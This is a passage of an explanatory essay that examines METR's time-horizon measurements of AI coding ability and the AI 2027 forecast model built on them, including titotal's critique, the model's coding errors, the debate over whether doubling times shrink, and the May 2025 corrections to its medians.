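But these adjustments, like the correction, mostly lower the horizon estimates of the newest and strongest models and barely change those of older ones, so they also lengthen the doubling time a little. Between the first GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 138 days on average if Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, and about every 153 days if it was seven. The change is modest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler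 (2026), similarly found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under alternative treatments of the human times.

### Whether the measurements can separate the projections

By February 2026 the best models could do so many of the tasks that a METR progress report (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the technology site The Decoder, gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. No task takes more than 30 hours.

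The next table shows arithmetic projections, again, for each doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute time horizon in late November 2025.

| Date | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1 measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early February 2026 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Early May 2026 | 10 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early version) |
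| Late November 2026 | 19 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours | outside the reliable range |

Taken at face value, the two measurements favour the faster trends, but neither excludes the slowest. An error of a factor of two around 12 hours gives a range of 6 to 24 hours, and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview also contains all three of the May predictions. In early 2026 the trends had not yet separated by more than the error of a single measurement. By November the slowest and fastest differed almost fivefold, but all three predictions were then above the 16 hours at which METR considers these tasks unreliable.

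METR's fitting rule leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, according to *The Customer Is the Builder*, which follows the rule in its own projection. This keeps unreliable values out of the trend, but for the 1.1 series it also excludes the models that would show most clearly whether the pace since 2024 has continued.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. It also reports that METR found some capabilities still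 improving exponentially. All three trends in the table are exponential, so that finding doesn't by itself favour one of them.

The same article says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 figure was seven months. Four months is close to the pace since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1. Confusing the two rates shifts the projected date of the one-month horizon by most of a year.

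Newsroom America reports that when METR's new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Programs can check the answers to most of the older tasks, and training works best on such problems. A trend measured on checkable tasks could reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) on schedule while models still lacked the judgement that a month of research requires.

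A different kind of evidence suggests that progress did speed up at Anthropic. On 5 November METR reported on an 11-week investigation of the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and converting it to a doubling time requires assuming a fixed relation between the index and the time horizon. The finding still counts against the idea that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-time boost that had already run out.

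The fastest projection, February 2027, will be the first to be tested. Confirming it directly would require many month-long tasks with reliable human completion times, which are slow and expensive to collect. Ruling it out would be easier. At 89 days per doubling, the best models would have a horizon of more than 90 hours by late November 2026, so tasks of one to two weeks would be long enough to show that they had fallen well short.

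## How the AI 2027 forecast turned doubling times into a superhuman-coder date

METR extends a straight line to a one-month horizon. For the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic started from the same measurements but ran thousands of simulations to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. They published this time-horizon method in April 2025, together with a second method that adds separate estimates for what METR's tasks leave out. Both methods assume no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious supply-chain disruption.

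### The start and the target

Every simulation starts in April 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this figure no range, although METR's estimate had clear error bars. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objected to the omission. Lifland and Jurkovic replied that a range would be plausible but wouldn't change the result much. They are right about the size of the effect, because halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling to the more than 16 already required.

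The target horizon is far less certain. Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured against the best human programmers, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He then converted this estimate to METR's scale. He thought the same system would have a much longer horizon there, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and the people METR timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. The conversion raised his median to 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

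That twentyfold adjustment adds 4.3 doublings, which delay the date by 19 months if each doubling takes a constant 4.5 months, or by about five months if d is 0.9.

Jurkovic put the required horizon at 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two work-years. He pointed out that METR's human testers would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they often fail at longer tasks. AI systems might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before they reach a horizon of years. He expected a system with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research and development with a little help from colleagues. He treated Lifland's median of 10 years as a sensible upper bound.

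### The current doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic weighed three doubling times from METR's first paper: about 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They gave no formula, noting only that the longer trends are more robust while the recent ones are faster. The SWE-bench figure deserved the least weight because that benchmark's time estimates are faulty. The geometric mean of the other two is about five months. Using that instead of 4.5 would delay a 10-year horizon by about seven months if the doubling time stayed constant.

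The forecast's larger choice was to extend a recent doubling time over more than 16 doublings. titotal argued that the recent speedup might be noise or a temporary bump, and that a long-range forecast should estimate the long-run doubling time instead of today's. At a constant doubling time of seven months, reaching Lifland's 10-year horizon takes nine and a half years, compared with six years at 4.5 months. The authors didn't change the 4.5-month figure in response, but in December 2025 they added a note to the forecast saying that they had extended it as a long-term trend.

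### The mixture of growth shapes

Each simulation then draws one of three growth shapes and keeps it throughout. Lifland gave 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

Lifland told AXRP that he gave the two main possibilities similar weight because he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but wasn't sure there was much empirical support for this, and many other people seemed to disagree. He added that the group had put much less work into this model than into its successor, in which he gives shrinking doubling times a probability of about 90%.

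Each simulation draws one growth shape rather than using an average of them. With the other inputs at their medians, a simulation reaches the 10-year horizon after 37, 73 or 168 months, depending on the shape it draws. Lifland's weights give an average growth factor of 0.965, which no simulation uses, and a single run with that value would take 57 months.

This makes the median sensitive to the weights. If the shape were the only uncertain input, a 45% weight on shrinking doublings would put the median at 73 months, and a weight just above 50% would move it to 37 months. Uncertainty in the other inputs smooths out that jump, but a few percentage points can still shift the median noticeably when two groups of simulations are nearly equal in size and three years apart.

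Every superexponential run fixed the rate of change at exactly 10%, so the forecast gave no weight to 5% or 15%. titotal found it hard to understand why one of the model's most influential parameters had no uncertainty, and complained that the authors hadn't explained why they chose 10%. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland acknowledged that the team had spent little time comparing functions before publication and had used a simple one. He had already added a range for the rate in May 2025, which barely changed the median.

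### From months of progress to calendar dates

The simulation measures doubling times in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of four months, with an interval from two weeks to 30 months, for the further progress needed to increase both speed and the number of copies 30-fold. They first estimated 6.9 months for a system that began at human cost and speed, then cut that roughly in half because, on METR's tasks, AI systems were already about five times faster than people and five to ten times cheaper on average.

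The program then converts progress into calendar time by letting AI speed up the research. It treats half of AI progress as coming from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and only the algorithmic half speeds up. In the code, as titotal reconstructed it, the pace of algorithmic progress is

V = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Here P is the total progress required, p is the progress made so far, m₀ is the research speedup at the start (about 1.1), and m₁ is the speedup once the superhuman coder exists. Lifland's median for m₁ was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The overall pace is the average of V and 1, because the half of progress that comes from computing doesn't speed up. The program moves forward one day at a time until p reaches P.

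V depends only on the fraction of the journey completed, so the speedup shortens every wait by the same proportion. Adding up the days gives

calendar wait = 2P · (1 − ln((1 + m₁)/(1 + m₀)) / ln(m₁/m₀))

This is 52% of P with Lifland's medians and 60% with Jurkovic's. This benefit is smaller for waits that run past about 2029, because the code slows progress from then on.

The last step subtracts a median of 1.2 months because companies' internal models may be more capable than their released ones. The next table applies these steps to the median inputs. Its dates come from this arithmetic, not from published results, and leave out the slowdown after 2029.

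| Growth shape | Lifland: weight | Progress needed | Arrival | Jurkovic: weight | Progress needed | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 45% | 41 months | December 2026 | 40% | 33 months | October 2026 |
| Constant | 45% | 77 months | July 2028 | 50% | 49 months | July 2027 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 10% | 172 months | August 2032 | 10% | 75 months | November 2028 |

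With Lifland's estimates, assuming that doubling times shrink instead of staying constant brings the superhuman-coder date forward by 19 months. The difference was 36 months before accounting for AI speeding up research, so the speedup roughly halves it. The speedup also shortens the doublings in a "constant" run, from a little over four calendar months at the start to about one at the end. titotal therefore considered the label "exponential" misleading, and the authors later added that it applies before the effects of AI research automation.

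Lifland's published median, August 2027, falls between the dates for shrinking and constant doubling times, as expected from a nearly even mixture of the two. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the median simulation needed roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Without a research speedup, counting 60 months from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2030, about two and a half years after the published median. Keeping the speedup but removing the shrinking doubling times would delay the median by only about a year, to around mid-2028.

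On these figures, the research speedup contributed more to the 2027 median than the possibility that doubling times would shrink. A bug in the code also made that speedup too strong, and the authors later corrected it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later. It attributed much of the difference to smaller research speedups before full coding automation.

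### The published medians

The superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027 in about 55% of Lifland's simulations. The table gives the original medians by method, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
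| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The row for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines the views of three professional forecasters. They gave no forecast with the time-horizon method, so their 2032 and 2033 dates don't come from the same extrapolation.

Lifland's overall median was more than two years later than his time-horizon result, with no change to the doubling time. He set it later because he trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps model more and thought the factors neither model covered were more likely to delay the milestone than to hasten it.

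Extending METR's trend had nevertheless led Lifland to expect AGI sooner. He told AXRP that his median was in the mid-2030s about a year before publication and moved to around 2031 after the work on the time-horizon forecast.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks from METR that are scored rather than marked pass or fail. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks and asked when AI systems would average 1.5, roughly the score they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores pointed to 2026.

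Each forecaster entered their own range for the date into the simulation, which never used that curve directly. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal complained that the write-up made the fitted curve look like an input, and that the fit had assumed a ceiling well above the best human score. The authors clarified the text and largely conceded that the RE-Bench step served little purpose.

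From there, the method adds up the progress needed to get from high scores on RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated seven gaps, in months at the 2024 pace. These are their medians:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
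| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

In the second method, the growth shape affects only the time-horizon gap, which takes far fewer doublings to close than the time-horizon method requires. Lifland expected an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours when AI systems reached the RE-Bench target. The gap closes five doublings later, at a horizon of about two work-weeks. With a doubling time of three months, the midpoint of his range for that stage, five doublings take about 12 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, 15 if they are constant and 18 if each is 10% longer. In the time-horizon method, the time needed varies by more than ten years across the same three shapes.

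A less defensible reason for this narrow spread is that the program applied the three-month doubling time to every simulation, including those with constant doublings. That figure was lower than today's 4.5 months, partly because Lifland allowed for growth to accelerate before the RE-Bench target. As titotal pointed out, a "constant" run therefore speeds up first and then becomes constant. The authors agreed that this was not ideal.

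The research speedup still matters a great deal because it acts on all seven gaps. In titotal's comparison, removing it from Lifland's simulation made the median date four years later.

The table also shows why FutureSearch's date was later. Its forecasters expected the time-horizon gap to take less progress than Lifland did, and they used the same range for the RE-Bench date. But their medians for the other six gaps add up to 62 months, compared with about 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. They worried, for example, that working without feedback would require AI systems to keep track of the changing and often unstated preferences of dozens of people. They disagreed with Lifland about what METR's tasks leave out, and a different doubling time would not have resolved that.

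### The curve on the website

Most readers saw a graph in a side note to the scenario rather than these parameters. The graph showed the 80% horizons of past models and a curve rising through them to tasks several years long by March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier.

Lifland drew this curve separately from the simulation, choosing its parameters so that it reached a suitable horizon at about the date in the scenario. He had planned to replace it with a typical run from the model but ran out of time before publication.

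The scenario's date didn't come from the simulation either. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast was mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

The curve also didn't match its caption because of a coding error. The code was meant to make each doubling of the horizon about 15% faster, but it applied that speedup to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, which is the curve's height on a logarithmic chart.

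Doubling the horizon is very different from doubling its height, which is the number of doublings above one second. A horizon of 8 seconds has a height of three. Doubling the height to six gives a horizon of about a minute, doubling it again to 12 gives a little over an hour, and doubling it once more to 24 gives more than two work-years. Each step contains twice as many doublings of the horizon as the step before and takes less time, so the horizon's doubling time falls much faster than 15% per doubling.

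titotal had noticed the symptom before the authors found the cause. On the published curve, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, while going from 16 to about 30 took only a year, a drop of a third. The graph had other faults too. It placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the curve fitted poorly.

Titotal's critique objected to how the graph was used as well as to its accuracy. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, had added newly released AI models to versions of the graph and presented the close fit as evidence for AI 2027's prediction, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to be sure. Readers would naturally take the fit as a test of the forecasting model, but that model had not generated the curve.

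In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors apologised for the bug and agreed that they should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. They denied presenting the curve as the model's output and said it was meant to show the progression in the scenario. They also compared it with simulations that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve was at the edge of that group, with higher horizons than a typical run in 2025 but similar ones by early 2027. The curve they had meant to draw was well inside the group.

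They argued from this that the mistake had understated their case. A typical run had lower horizons in 2025, so the same new models would have been further ahead of it and looked like stronger evidence for early dates. That is a fair point about the direction of the evidence, but they also conceded that the evidence was minor and mostly concerned how fast horizons were doubling. Over a few months, a constant doubling time of about four months predicts almost the same horizons as a shrinking one that starts at 4.5 months, so the new models could be evidence for a short current doubling time but were little evidence of whether later doublings would be shorter still.

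## Reasons for and against assuming that doublings get shorter

Lifland gave shrinking doubling times a probability of 45% in April 2025 and about 90% in the later model, but past measurements had little to do with either figure. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wrote in his series of posts, *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's data. One of the forecast's authors replied, mostly agreeing with him about the data, which hardly distinguish shrinking doubling times from constant ones. The team had included shrinking doubling times because of arguments about what long tasks require.

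### The argument from infinite horizons

Kwa and colleagues made this argument briefly in METR's original paper, and the AI Futures Project developed it in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It has three premises:

- An AI system that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because its success rate never drops below the threshold.
- Companies will eventually build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.
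- If every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, a finite amount of it gives only a finite horizon.

It follows that at some point doublings must start to need less effective compute than earlier ones. If effective compute grows steadily, they also take less time. The last premise is arithmetic, but people dispute the other two.

Whether a horizon can be infinite depends on what it measures. Suppose we rated chess engines by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them. The rating would rise while engines were weaker than grandmasters, then become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough. A direct measure of move quality would show no such jump.

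The AI Futures Project uses a human-relative horizon of this kind. Some of its critics instead treat a horizon as a measure of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, so there is always a harder task. The project saw the appeal of this view but had not found a precise version of it. It expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The bend the project predicts in the horizon trend therefore comes partly from measuring AI systems in human working time.

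Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out in April 2025 that a human-relative scale doesn't guarantee an infinite horizon. METR records whether an AI system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. If the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, even for a system that outperforms every human.

By December the AI Futures Project thought this less likely. It had added a condition that the AI must work at least as fast as a typical coder at the company and use no more than a proportional share of the computing power. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and compute, which a better system can spend on checking and trying again. The project illustrated this with human coders who run 100 times as fast as normal. They could attempt a task 100 times within the limit, and if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds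 with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is above 80% when p is above 1.6%. But the coders must be able to tell which attempt succeeded, which may be much of the difficulty on a project lasting years.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that AI systems may fail long tasks because the tasks have many steps, each with a small chance of a mistake that the system never repairs. Hilton describes a simple model of this, which he credits to Toby Ord, in which the risk stays the same throughout the task:

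P(success) = e^(−λt)

The 80% horizon is the length of task, in human working hours, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It equals 0.22/λ, where λ is the rate of unrepaired, fatal mistakes per hour, so a horizon of 10 work-years requires an average of one fatal mistake per 45 work-years. Halving the rate doubles the horizon, and only a rate of exactly zero makes it infinite. If such mistakes limit AI systems, the possibility of an infinite horizon is no reason to expect doublings to get easier.

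Hilton suggests another model that explains the data about as well. In this model, an AI's success depends on the hardest step in a task, and longer tasks are more likely to contain an especially hard one. People have completed every task that METR can time, so there is a limit to how hard those steps can be. A system whose ability passed that limit could have an infinite time horizon. METR's longer tasks have both more steps and harder ones, so we can't tell from its results whether the number of steps or their difficulty matters more.

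*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* points out that a superintelligent system could also have a horizon that is enormous but finite. The AI Futures Project thought this might still imply that doublings get shorter. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months reaches a million work-years in 2037. Anyone who expects, on other evidence, a system with that horizon sooner has to expect doublings to get shorter.

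That defence depends on already expecting superintelligence by a particular date. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* similarly says that the whole argument somewhat begs the question. If constant doublings can never produce superintelligence, perhaps the current approach will never produce it. The argument shows that expecting constant doublings conflicts with expecting superintelligence, but not which expectation to give up.

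Even if all three premises hold, doublings might start getting shorter too late to affect the forecast. A superhuman coder needs a long horizon but not an infinite one, and doublings of constant length can reach Lifland's 10 work-years. The AI Futures Project accepted that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, though it guessed that doublings would noticeably shorten earlier.

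The forecast depends heavily on when doublings start to get shorter. With the inputs from the worked example, reaching a 10-year horizon takes 73 months if doubling times stay constant and 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last from the outset. If doublings start to shrink at that rate only after the horizon reaches one month, it takes 63 months, which is only 10 months sooner than with constant doublings. The horizon still becomes infinite at a finite date.

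### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

Lifland's other argument supports an earlier start to the bend. He divides the skills a task requires into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes making plans, splitting up work, judging which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. On a months-long project, people split the work into parts, attempt each part, and revise the plan when something fails. They repeat this process within each part.

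Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on agency skills, which are similar across projects. One improvement in agency should therefore help with many long tasks, so a doubling should need less effective compute for long tasks than for short ones.

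titotal doubted that this was true of people and doubted it even more for language models. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. In titotal's view, an amateur could do a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. titotal added that they had never worked at an AI company. Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged a related problem, which was that each longer horizon might require a large amount of training on tasks of that length.

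The two sides partly address different questions. Longer tasks may need few additional skills, as Lifland argues, but those skills may still be hard to teach because there are few examples to learn from. Whether doublings get shorter depends on which effect is larger, and neither side measured that.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* also questions whether the pattern in people carries over to AI. Employers use week-long work trials to fill jobs that last for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks resemble a work trial more than an ordinary day's work.

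Shrinking doublings are still plausible, according to the post, because a system that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. By then, its horizon on METR's tasks might already be several months. If doublings start to shorten at one week of real work, and that corresponds to four months on METR's scale, the shortening starts four doublings later than a reader of METR's chart would expect. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is an 18-month delay.

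It is also unclear what the scale means at that length. METR pointed out in its January note that most months-long work involves other people, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean working for three years with a manager's usual feedback or with none, and the tasks provide no basis for choosing between these readings. The two could easily have different growth factors.

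### Software that AI systems can check for themselves

In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that doublings were already getting shorter for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. An AI system can write its own tests for these tasks, run them, and keep fixing whatever fails. Mistakes then delay the project instead of ruining it, and an infinite horizon requires this sort of ability to recover from mistakes.

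The author tentatively put the 50% horizon for such tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be about four times. The evidence included a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself and two large software projects the author had set up. On each project, AI systems completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work, although the code was poor and they needed occasional reminders to keep going.

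This is evidence that AI systems can sometimes sustain very long projects, but weaker evidence about the growth factor, because the author was judging from demonstrations and had no measurements over time. A twentyfold gap is 4.3 doublings, and two trends with the same constant doubling time can be that far apart. The author's surprise suggests that the gap had widened, but the author had only expected the earlier figure of four and had not measured it.

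The result may also not apply to all of a superhuman coder's job. Redwood Research estimated a far shorter horizon at 90% reliability, and the forecasts behind *AI 2027* use 80%. Most research at AI companies needs expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try, and the author thought AI systems' judgement was improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. Even so, the apparent bend was one of several reasons the author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

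### The speedup since 2024

The faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 could be the start of a continuing acceleration, a one-time change in pace, or partly a measurement error. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed with titotal that the faster growth wasn't strong evidence that doublings are getting shorter.

The project also conceded that one of its original arguments was wrong. In a footnote to its April 2025 forecast, it had cited the shrinking gap between training a model and releasing it, from about seven months for GPT-4 to one month for xAI's Grok 3, as a sign of faster-than-exponential growth. titotal showed that the shrinking gap instead means the true trend is less steep than release dates imply. If the gap shrank by six months, the underlying progress took six months longer than the time between the releases.

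Measurement error could also account for some of the speedup. In its January note, METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of its longest tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo gave two reasons for leaning against the theory that doublings get shorter. First, progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where the theory doesn't predict shorter doublings, so a common cause seemed more likely. Second, that cause could be reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and which companies began rapidly expanding in 2024.

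That expansion can't continue at the same pace. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50% increases it fiftyfold without using more compute in total. After that, raising the share further can at most double it, and any other growth has to come from a larger total. Kokotajlo therefore expected progress to slow towards its long-run rate, starting at about the time he was writing. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the speedup was the upturn expected in theory a year or two before horizons become infinite.

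METR's measurements in early 2026 fit the faster trends better and showed no sign of a return to the older, slower trend. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but a short, constant doubling time explains the measurements about as well as doublings that get shorter. Telling the two apart would take a longer series of reliable measurements, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027.

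### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces past data. Lifland and Jurkovic hadn't tried this before publishing their forecast. titotal did, using Jurkovic's median inputs, and found that the model fitted past horizons moderately well with constant doubling times and badly with shrinking ones. The AI Futures Project saw the same pattern with Lifland's inputs.

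The cause was the same coding error that had overstated the research speedup in the forecast. The program interpolated the speedup itself on a logarithmic scale. When the program was run backwards, the speedup fell below 1, as if earlier AI systems had slowed research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the amount above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would have kept the speedup above 1. At the halfway point, the published code gave a speedup of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

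GPT-3 shows how much this matters. In METR's data, it has an 80% horizon of about two seconds, which is 8.8 doublings below the 15 minutes at which the simulation starts. The table, calculated from Lifland's median inputs, shows how many months before April 2025 each version reaches a two-second horizon. OpenAI released GPT-3 about 58 months before April 2025.

| Version of the code | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
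| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 48 months | 109 months |
| Corrected | 39 months | 68 months |

The error made past progress look too slow, which stretched both backcasts. This made the constant version more accurate, because a doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for those years, but it made the shrinking version less accurate, because its earlier doublings were already long. With the error corrected, the shrinking version misses GPT-3's date by 10 months and the constant version misses it by 19.

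The AI Futures Project's own plots changed in the same way. The version with shrinking doubling times fitted much better, while the version with constant doubling times became worse for the three earliest models and better from 2024 onwards. The project attributed much of the improved fit to luck, since it hadn't tested its forecasting model against past data when choosing the inputs, which would have revealed the error.

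The corrected backcast is still poor evidence that doublings get shorter. It rules out a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, which the forecasters chose partly to match recent progress. But a constant 6.6 months would fit GPT-3 exactly, and so could a slow constant pace followed by a faster one. titotal also fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's data. They matched it about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

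The authors gave backcasts limited weight because they had only one noisy trend, which METR had assembled from three sets of tasks with different properties, and because they doubted that GPT-3 had a meaningful 80% horizon. The oldest models also provide much of the trend's apparent curvature, so anyone who discounts them has less reason to reject constant doubling times, or even lengthening ones, which also backcast poorly.

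### How Lifland arrived at 0.92

The original growth factor of 0.9 came with very little explanation. titotal found one supporting claim in a graph elsewhere in *AI 2027*, that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings, and if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time roughly halves over that many doublings. The 0.9 factor is therefore consistent with the claim, though the claim was itself a guess.

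For the later model, Lifland's blind guesses about difficulty implied a d of about 0.93 for shorter tasks and 0.7 for longer ones. For the first figure, he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks. Both steps are two doublings, but the second starts 5.3 doublings further along. Since 0.93^5.3 is 0.68, he was in effect guessing that the second step would take about two-thirds as much progress as the first.

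For the second, he compared going from one week to four weeks with going from one year to four years. The starting points are 5.6 doublings apart, and 0.7^5.6 is about 0.13, so he expected the step in years to take about an eighth as much progress as the step in weeks.

No single growth factor fits both answers. Matching the total change between hours and years would require a d of about 0.8, but Lifland chose a median of 0.92, close to his estimate for the shorter tasks. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that a value like 0.7 fits past data poorly when projected backward and seemed too aggressive compared with extrapolations of other trends. Past data therefore influenced his choice, even though he considered them weak evidence.

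With d at the compromise value of 0.92, going from one to four years takes 62% as much progress as going from one to four weeks, much more than the 13% Lifland had guessed. In the worked example, reaching a 10-year horizon takes 42 months with d at 0.92, 37 months with the original 0.9, and 22 months with 0.8. Lifland said his estimates were not very strong evidence about d, but he gave them substantial weight because he had so little other evidence.

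## What the 2025 corrections to the AI 2027 model did to its medians

Lifland's 2025 corrections together moved the median of his time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They had more to do with how much AI speeds up research than with the growth factor, which drew much of the criticism. Changes to the growth shape account for only about a fifth of the delay.

### The May 2025 update

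Lifland dated the first corrections 7 May 2025, although titotal noted that they appeared on the website only in June. Peter Johnson, an outside critic, had suggested or inspired all of them. They moved the time-horizon median by 18 months, to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030.

An appendix to the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic lists the effect of each change. A plus sign means a later median.

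| Change | Time-horizon model (months) | Benchmarks-and-gaps model (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Shrinking doublings become likelier as horizons grow | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
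| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| Sum of the rows above | +21 | +13 |
| Published change in the median | +18 | +15 |

The individual effects don't add up to the published totals because Lifland estimated each one from 5,000 simulations, which leaves an error of a month or two in each figure. Several such errors can easily produce gaps of three months and two months. The changes may also interact. For example, if AI speeds up research less, each extra month of required progress takes more calendar time.

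The largest change corrected an assumption that the forecasters hadn't realised they were making. The AI Futures Project later explained that the April model treated software progress as if it never got harder. If AI systems doubled the pace of research and kept it there, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. The update assumes that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. Lifland took this rule from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of how AI could automate its own development.

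Suppose, for example, that total research effort to date has been doubling every year, and AI systems then permanently double the amount of research done each year. Under the old assumption, the next three years bring six years' worth of software progress. Under the new one, they bring 3.9 years' worth, because total effort grows 15-fold (3.9 doublings) instead of eightfold (three doublings). The gain never exceeds one year, however long the doubled pace lasts. To keep software progress above its old pace, AI systems have to multiply annual research by a growing factor.

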